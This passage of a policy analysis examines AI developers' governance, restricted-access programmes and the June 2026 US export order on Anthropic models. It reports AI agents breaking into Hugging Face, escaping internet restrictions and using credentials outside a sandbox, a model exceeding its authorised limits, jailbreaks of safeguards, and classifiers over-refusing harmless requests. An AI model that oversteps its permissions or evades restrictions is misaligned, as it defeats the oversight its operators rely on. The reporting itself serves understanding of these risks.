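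The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have challenged the deal because they protect charitable assets. They let it go ahead on conditions, which Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, described in October 2025:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
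- A safety and security committee of the foundation can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors who were not also directors of the company.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

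The first condition goes well beyond a public benefit corporation's ordinary balancing duty. The third leaves the arrangement weak because it requires only two separate directors, so all the others could serve on both boards and would be supervising themselves.

The foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI. It can't pay its directors a dividend, but it can make bigger grants when OpenAI's shares rise, and its directors presumably care about the grants. For them, *d* may be much higher than it would be if the money could only buy a nicer office.

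Musk, who had given the non-profit roughly $40 million, sued to undo OpenAI's turn towards profit. In May 2026 a federal jury in California found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding. The ruling removed a threat to the new structure but did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. It leaves the two attorneys general as the most plausible outside enforcers. If OpenAI goes ahead with its postponed listing, buyers will face no cap on their returns.

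### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it was never a non-profit. Anthropic explains in its prospectus that, under the public benefit form, its directors' duty also covers people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce that duty. People harmed by an AI model therefore cannot sue to enforce it unless they hold enough stock, and most of the stockholders who can sue would bear the cost of extra caution.

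Anthropic's founders gave the power to elect some directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of stock, Class T, with no claim on profits. According to Anthropic, the trust has five trustees, and its rules should insulate them from any financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original schedule, in which the trustees would elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three. They now elect four of seven.

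NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or order a delay. It can remove its own directors and elect others, who could then outvote the rest of the board and do either. The trust also gets advance notice of certain decisions. These include the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the company's charter. That notice gives the trust a chance to act before Anthropic hands the model's weights to someone else, but it doesn't protect against theft.

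For part of 2026, the trust was entitled to a majority of the board but did not have one. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors from the trust and three from stockholders. According to loops, the chief executive normally breaks a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat. The delay is a little surprising because the trust exists mainly to choose directors.

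The trustees also choose their own successors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four in office in October: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who are not specialists can still dismiss a reckless director, but they would need good advice to recognise one.

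Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The November 2026 listing then gave much of the remaining power to the seven founders. They jointly hold one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Employees received Class E stock, which carries a vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

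Some override is reasonable, because five people who choose their own successors and have no money at stake could make a terrible decision. Fried's complaint about Ben & Jerry's would then apply to a much more important company. But employees are an awkward group to rely on because they own stock. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that non-founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. If the trust tried to hold back a profitable model, the deciding votes might belong to people with much the same financial interest as OpenAI's staff had in 2023. Many of them presumably joined because they worry about AI, though, so their votes are hard to predict.

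The founders' control will eventually end. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if the number of founders in the company that holds the Class F share stays below three for 90 days in a row. The founders' and employees' special shares then disappear, which leaves the trust in a much stronger position.

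Public investors, who paid $83 a share, have very little say because together they can never have more than 49.9% of the vote. Amazon and Google each own stakes worth over $100 billion, but as business partners they mostly hold Class N stock, which normally has no vote. This arrangement protects the founders from investors who want faster sales, but it also makes the company's restraint depend heavily on seven people.

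Those seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $19.9 billion at the offering price, and so would keep about $4 billion. A founder who cared only about the money they kept would count only a fifth of any gain in the share price, which matches the *d* of 0.2 in the example. A founder who also cares about the causes that receive the rest would count more of it. Anthropic also put about 5% of the company, worth some $70 billion at the same price, into a fund for public benefit.

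| | Who elects the company's directors | Cap on investors' returns | Share set aside for public purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 to 2025 | Non-profit board in control | Up to 100 times the investment | Everything above the caps |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | Foundation elects all of them | None | About 26% at first, plus a warrant |
| Anthropic since its listing | Trust elects four, founders in effect elect three | None | About 5%, plus the founders' pledges |

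None of these arrangements limits who may buy access to a model. If they work at all, they do so by changing what the people in charge want or who those people are.

### When the surplus buys chips

Glaeser and Shleifer's low value of *d* made sense for a manager who could spend a surplus only on comforts. The head of an AI developer can spend it on computing power for the next model, which may be what he or she wants most. This is just as true of someone who sincerely believes the world will be safer if a careful company stays at the frontier.

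Let *k* be the share of each surplus dollar that goes on computing power, and suppose the manager values that part at its full price and the rest at 0.2:

*d* = *k* × 1 + (1 − *k*) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8*k*

In the release example, the manager switches from waiting to releasing once *d* passes 0.25, which happens when *k* is above 0.0625. So if just over 6% of the surplus is spent on computing, the non-profit behaves like the ordinary firm.

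The real share is far higher. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. About $2.4 billion of that went on serving customers. The other $6.6 billion or so was nearly half of the revenue left after serving costs. With *k* at 0.5, *d* is 0.6, and a manager would have to count 12% of the total harm before deciding to wait. That is more than the 5% that falls on the firm, but less than the 20% an ordinary firm would have to count. Even a weakened discount therefore helps somewhat, but the decision to wait still depends mostly on the directors' consciences.

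Long-term contracts could push *d* higher still. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, came to about $895.4 billion in the amended prospectus of 2 November, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The payments stretch over about two decades, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion, so a year's revenue at that rate would not quite cover the first year's commitments, even before salaries. If a company risks losing its data centres by missing a payment, an extra dollar of revenue can be worth more than a dollar to it, and *d* rises above one.

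Anthropic is currently far from that point. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The listing should bring in about $79.4 billion more, and a private placement of shares added $26 billion. Together these would cover commitments at the first year's rate for more than three years with no revenue. Amodei can therefore reasonably argue that going public made it easier to wait. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing he promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment, and not to bend to business or political pressure.

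By making these commitments, Anthropic has bet that its revenue will keep growing very fast. This doesn't show that it would release a dangerous model to pay for them, and the total may overstate the financial pressure, since Anthropic can cancel some contracts early. Without the commitments, it might have too few chips to stay at the frontier. A trust that elects directors can do little about this pressure, because if a new board wanted to slow down, the company would still owe what the previous board had signed for.

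### Pauses and a withdrawn promise

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Commercial pressure could explain why Anthropic changed its promise to pause, but a company that cared only about preventing harm might have done the same. One company's pause prevents little harm if an equally capable and perhaps less careful rival carries on. The change shows that the promise was only as firm as the board's wish to keep it. Anthropic's earlier policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, and a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests is loose enough to permit either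 version of the policy. Outsiders can't tell whether the trustees agreed with the change, objected to it or had little say.

Anthropic has still paused some work. In August 2026 it halted external cybersecurity evaluations, and it stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the amended prospectus, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its definition of research progress that AI has dramatically accelerated, which Rijo explains would trigger extra safety rules. Amodei's promise on listing day had no exception for rivals, but the policy does. A costly delay while competitors carried on would be a harder test, showing whether the company follows the promise or the policy.

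OpenAI's pauses were larger and followed a serious failure. In July 2026 a swarm of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had imposed a two-week pause on training aimed at deployment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent in another training run got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

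OpenAI lost time and money in these pauses, but the release inequality explains them without any influence from the foundation. In the example, even a firm with no limit on profit waits once the added risk rises above 4%. A public break-in raises everyone's estimate of the risk, and it probably raises the firm's share of the cost too, because regulators and customers are watching. Meta is a conventional company under Mark Zuckerberg's control, with neither a non-profit parent nor a trust. It also delayed an AI model in 2026 over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

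OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before any customer had used the model. It had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). However, GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only in September, so OpenAI gave up only the extra revenue an update would have brought in, and businesses are unlikely to pay much for an agent that exceeds its instructions.

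The foundation's safety committee had the power to block that release, but OpenAI's managers could have shelved it for commercial reasons, with the committee agreeing. A record of the committee stopping a launch that management wanted would be much stronger evidence that the structure works, and neither the pauses nor the shelved release provides one.

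## Project Glasswing and access for approved customers only

Approved-customer access restricts who can buy a model, unlike the profit limit at OpenAI and the trust at Anthropic. Anthropic used this approach in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to sell openly, and called the programme Project Glasswing.

### Who got Mythos Preview

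Anthropic chose the first customers itself. It began with eleven launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model, Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and repair them before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had already found thousands of unknown flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it.

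Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, or about $2 million each if split evenly among the first 50 or so organisations. Once the free usage ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The output price was five times that of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. Customers accessed the hosted model directly from Anthropic or through the big cloud companies, so they never received the weights.

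On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that they were chosen because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

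By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and repairing them had become slower than finding them. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need such tools, but it had admitted only about 200 organisations, at most a thousandth of that number.

Anthropic's April announcement did not explain how it would monitor what customers did with the model. In June Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including those sent through cloud resellers. It promised to use them only for safety and to log every time a person looked at them. With these records it can spot an attack spread over many innocent-looking requests.

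A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement and kept using it, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported two weeks later. They reportedly did not use it for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim that they had got in through a contractor's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Approving 50 organisations means trusting everyone in them who has a login, as well as their contractors.

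### One model sold as two products

On 9 June Anthropic released one model as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anyone can buy Fable 5. It comes with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and Anthropic tells the user. Mythos 5 has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and at first only Glasswing customers could use it. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

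Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Approving a customer therefore came to mean deciding which safeguards to remove for them.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the public version came less than three months after Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. As late as 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built the safeguards a general release would need. A week later, it called its new safeguards robust enough.

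The two statements are compatible if Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise on 2 June but settled for strong, imprecise ones on 9 June. Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests, harmful or not, to the older model. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

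Since August, business customers have also been able to have Mythos scan their code without interacting with the model directly. They use a product called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access because the user cannot steer the model towards an attack. A list of flaws in widely used code would still help an attacker, who would then have to use other tools to exploit them.

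### The safety margin

A request to find flaws in a program can look the same whether it comes from the owner or from a thief. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware. Fable 5 should block all of these.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) or attacking a system with its owner's permission to test it. Fable 5 should block these too.
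- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Fable 5 allows many of these and blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign uses**, such as debugging. Fable 5 should allow these but sometimes blocks them by mistake.

The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks so that it misses fewer harmful ones. It also limits the effect of minor jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a user slightly past the classifier usually unlocks only requests in the margin. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

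The classifiers interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions, but almost all of the affected users were probably innocent. If one session in 10,000 were malicious, a million sessions would include 100 malicious ones. Classifiers that interrupted 5% of those million sessions and caught all 100 would also interrupt 49,900 harmless sessions.

A larger margin can still be worth having. Suppose it interrupts another 20,000 harmless sessions, at $5 each in lost time, for a total cost of $100,000. If it also stops two more malicious sessions, the benefit exceeds the cost if each would have caused more than $50,000 of expected harm, and a serious cyberattack can easily cost more than that. However, the developer loses annoyed customers and bears only part of the harm, so it has a commercial reason to make the margin too small. Anthropic's choice of a large margin is some evidence of caution, though it also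 had its reputation and its relations with the government to protect.

In June, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, which led to a government order and the suspension of both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. Some users had already complained that Anthropic's filters blocked harmless requests, according to Fortune (2026).

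The trade-off has since improved. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier refusals came from imprecise classifiers and added no safety.

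Vetting customers is another way to reduce the disruption that classifiers cause for legitimate users. If only one in a million sessions from approved security teams is malicious, classifiers that interrupt 5% of sessions would interrupt about 50,000 sessions to stop a single attack. In that case, it makes sense to relax the classifiers for those teams.

### Tiers, identity checks and revocation

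In October, Anthropic added Mythos models to its Cyber Verification Program and moved Glasswing's members into the program's top tier. OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which has had two tiers since August.

| Tier | Work it supports | Who can apply | Main checks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business check |
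| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Professional evidence, background checks, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations | Review with the US government, up to 25 users |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, checking repairs | Organisations and individuals | Identity check, and a hardware key for individuals |
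| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individual applicants to have a physical photo ID and may require a live selfie. OpenAI also makes individuals sign in with a hardware key, a small device that protects the account if someone steals the password.

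Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched the two tiers partly because many defenders were running into frequent refusals. Blue access barely reduces refusals of the riskiest requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test with requests such as getting around a login. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol model completed 1.5% of them, and the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%. Blue removes the outer filters, but the model's own training still makes it refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and supplies only to Red customers, completed 95.0%. Most of the risk is therefore in the Red tier, so OpenAI's vetting matters most there.

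OpenAI restricts its flagship GPT-6 Astra more tightly than GPT-5.6 Sol. Blue customers get Astra with the standard safeguards, and only Red customers get fewer refusals. Red customers need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model. Daybreak customers may not resell their access or build it into products for others. Anthropic allows some outside use with separate approval, for example when a security firm's staff operate Claude and the client sees only the finished work.

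Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic's published rules include no appeal to anyone outside the company. OpenAI's overview of Daybreak doesn't describe a procedure for revoking access, though OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October to add a hardware key or lose access.

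Anthropic has to notice misuse before it can revoke a customer's access for it, and it can't monitor all approved customers equally well. Most must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, but organisations that already have an exemption can use the programme with nothing stored. Anthropic is building a system that would run safety checks on data held in the customer's own cloud.

Vetting customers also does not prevent a model from exceeding its permissions on its own. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off test environment) where escaping was the only way to solve most of the tasks. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

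### Lessons from restricted drugs

American drug regulation has a longer record of restricting risky products to approved channels. Since 2007 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS, when a drug would otherwise be too dangerous to sell. Under the strictest programmes, only certified doctors may prescribe the drug and only certified pharmacies may dispense it. The manufacturer runs the programme and keeps the profit from the drug, but the FDA must approve the rules.

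Isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, has one of the strictest programmes, called iPLEDGE. Doctors, pharmacies and patients must all register. The pharmacist must check the system before handing over each supply, and patients who could become pregnant must regularly test negative for pregnancy.

Shin and colleagues (2011), in the *Journal of the American Academy of Dermatology*, compared patients in one health system before and after iPLEDGE replaced a looser scheme. Pregnancies exposed to isotretinoin fell from 3.11 to 2.67 per 1,000 courses of treatment, a difference that could be due to chance. The earlier scheme also had safeguards, so the study does not measure what would happen without restrictions.

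Controls on fast-acting fentanyl worked less well. The drug is meant for cancer patients who are already used to strong opioids, and it can kill people who are not. Doctors and pharmacies had to enrol, but Rollman and colleagues (2019) found in *JAMA* that about 35% to 55% of the patients who received it were not used to opioids. Enrolment identified prescribers to the manufacturers but did not ensure that doctors followed the rules.

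The evidence on REMS as a whole is poor, partly because the FDA depends on manufacturers for much of it. In 2013 the US health department's inspector general reviewed 49 programmes and reported that the FDA had found that only seven met all their goals. Nearly half of the manufacturers' assessments lacked information that the FDA had requested. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise publish most of the figures on their own programmes, and no regulator has to approve their admission rules.

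An AI developer that hosts its own model can inspect requests as they arrive and cut off a customer within minutes, whereas a drug company cannot see what happens to a pill after it leaves the pharmacy. But Anthropic's checks have to stop people who are trying to cause harm, while most acne patients want to avoid the harm that iPLEDGE guards against.

### Who gains from a short list

In April 2026 Anthropic, a private company, decided which banks, cloud companies and software makers would get early warning of flaws in every major operating system. That gives a company a lot of power over other people's security. Anthropic could reply that somebody had to choose, and that waiting for a public body to do so would have used up the defenders' head start. It was already talking to American officials and suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such work. In November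 Anthropic still decided who got access, and the only government role it described was in reviewing the top tier. A foreign hospital or power company has reason to dislike this arrangement with or without government review.

The first list also favoured large incumbents. Launch partners Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude and have invested in Anthropic. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security software, got the model in April. Smaller competitors that Anthropic had not picked could not apply for Mythos through the verification programme until October. Starting with big companies makes sense for the public, because repairing the most widely used code protects the most people. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and later set up a $35 million fund of Claude credits for similar work.

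Safety rules can become barriers to competition, as they have in the drug industry. Makers of some restricted drugs cited the restrictions when they refused to sell samples to generic manufacturers, which needed them for tests the FDA requires. In 2019 Congress passed the CREATES Act, which lets generic manufacturers sue for the samples. A security firm that Anthropic turned away for commercial reasons would have no comparable right and would find the motive hard to prove.

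Independent researchers have gained some access since April. They can now apply for Defense Access, which lets them use Mythos to analyse malware or confirm a flaw, and they usually get a decision in about two days. Only organisations can get the tiers for writing exploits and running test attacks. Anthropic can check a company's accreditation and internal controls more easily than a lone researcher's, but the restriction excludes some excellent security researchers who work alone. Anthropic also invites anyone to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. Outside evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before release.

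Restricting access is also good marketing, because it lets a developer claim that its model is too capable to sell openly. Approved customers can use their admission as marketing too. Elisity, a network security company, advertises itself as the first vendor of its kind to announce that it had joined the verification programme. Anthropic may also have lost little revenue by turning customers away, because it was short of computing power. When it released Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from standard subscriptions after two weeks and restore it once it had enough capacity.

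The flaws were real, though. Software maintainers repaired the ones that Anthropic described in April, including the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. For many other flaws that were still unrepaired, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let it prove later what it had found without revealing the details to attackers in the meantime. The restriction could be both a sensible precaution and good publicity.

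### The profit motive stays in place

Approved-customer access limits who can buy but leaves the profit motive in place, because the developer still keeps the profits and earns more by selling more.

In the invented release example, early release earned $1 billion and carried a 1% risk of $500 billion in harm, of which the firm would pay 5%. Suppose that selling only to vetted customers cuts both the revenue and the risk by 90%. The firm now earns $100 million and expects to pay 0.001 × 0.05 × $500 billion, or $25 million, so it still releases early. Society's expected loss falls from $5 billion to $500 million, entirely because risky buyers are kept out.

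The developer also has a financial reason to approve more buyers. Suppose an applicant would pay $1 million and add a one in 100,000 chance of the same harm. The expected harm is $5 million, but the firm's share is only $250,000, so it gains by approving the applicant. Society gains only if access is worth more than $5 million to the applicant.

Fable 5 let Anthropic resume selling to the general public. Anthropic has also cut the price of its Mythos models since April, from $125 to $40 per million output tokens, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Lower prices help defenders and bring in more business.

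So far Anthropic has kept strict checks for the riskier work. Red Team applicants have to show professional evidence and confirm that their organisation carries out background checks, and high demand has made them wait longer than the two-week target. But for Defense and Red Team Access, the company that decides on an application also earns money by approving it.

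## The June 2026 export licence order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A licence requirement moves the decision about who may use a model from the seller to the government. In June 2026 the US government imposed one on Anthropic for 18 days. It required a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5, which anyone could buy, or Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version for vetted customers. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone.

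### From release to withdrawal

On 2 June, a week before the two models came out, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI. It directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. Anthropic had already worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

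Anthropic released the models on Tuesday 9 June. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to provide cyberattack information that its safeguards should have blocked. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request. Amazon had mixed interests as Anthropic's reseller, investor and competitor.

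The two sides describe Friday differently. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model, with no earlier warning of a national security threat. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Other officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. The accounts are partly compatible, because officials could have spent those hours before setting a 90-minute deadline. The main disagreement was about the flaw, which Amodei argued was narrow.

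The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any country or providing it to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The term included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic shut down both models the same day and left its older ones running.

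The shutdown cut off many users who had nothing to do with the government's concern. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Politicians in France and Britain took the episode as proof that their countries depended too heavily on American AI companies.

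On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies listed in an annex to a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that he did not mention Fable 5, so the public still had neither model. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both, citing a new evaluation by the department, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

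### How export law reached a chatbot

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls on products with both civilian and military uses. It can require a company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction by sending it a private "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule.

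BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it published a wider rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic was much broader, because it covered every foreigner in the world and a product that had not previously needed an export licence.

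Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for finding such a risk, but knows of no precedent for using the second power against people from every country.

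Both powers apply only to certain acts. The simplest is an export, which means sending or taking something out of the United States, as Anthropic would do if it emailed a copy of Fable 5's weights to Lisbon.

When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law also treats this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Showing controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in California therefore counts as exporting it to Canada. Permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons under this rule, but people on work or student visas are.

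A deemed export requires a release, which must reveal something about the technology itself. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

How these rules apply to Fable 5 depends on what exactly the government is controlling. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates the possibilities:

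| What the licence covers | Who would need one | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who can reach the weights | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain such answers | The letter did not identify any |
| Any use of the hosted model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

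Controlling the weights fits the law best, but it would hardly have affected the public. It would mainly have kept some of Anthropic's researchers away from the model, perhaps including people the company needed to fix the safeguards. McGuire, a former White House official, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because of worries about the effect on American business.

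### The argument over hosted access

An engineer in Lisbon who uses Claude through her employer's account receives the model's answers but not its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of the model's technology is "a considerable stretch". The same applies to a foreign student using the model in Boston, because the answers don't show the student how the model works.

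BIS's own advisory opinions support this view. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless the provider also transfers technology or source code, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't already have this power. That reading is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency already claims.

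The government would probably reply by citing distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. If a rival can extract the technology this way, giving that rival access to the model may amount to releasing the technology.

Harvard Law Review argues, by analogy to ordinary software, that the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answer a release. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code.

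The analogy is strong as a reading of the existing rule but weaker as policy, because distillation may be easier or more valuable than reconstructing source code. But distillation takes a very large number of answers, so it would justify licensing bulk use much better than licensing everyone who asks a single question. It also has little to do with the reported trigger for the order, a way around the cybersecurity safeguards.

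The government could instead have argued that some answers are themselves controlled technology. Export law covers information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and instructions for building certain hacking tools might qualify. The user would receive that information, so it would clearly have been released. This seems to be the government's best legal argument, but it would support a ban on particular answers more easily than a ban on the whole model. To justify the wider ban, Commerce would need technical evidence that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate controlled answers from the rest.

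No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Its product depended on Claude, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers, described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", and asked the court to cancel the order.

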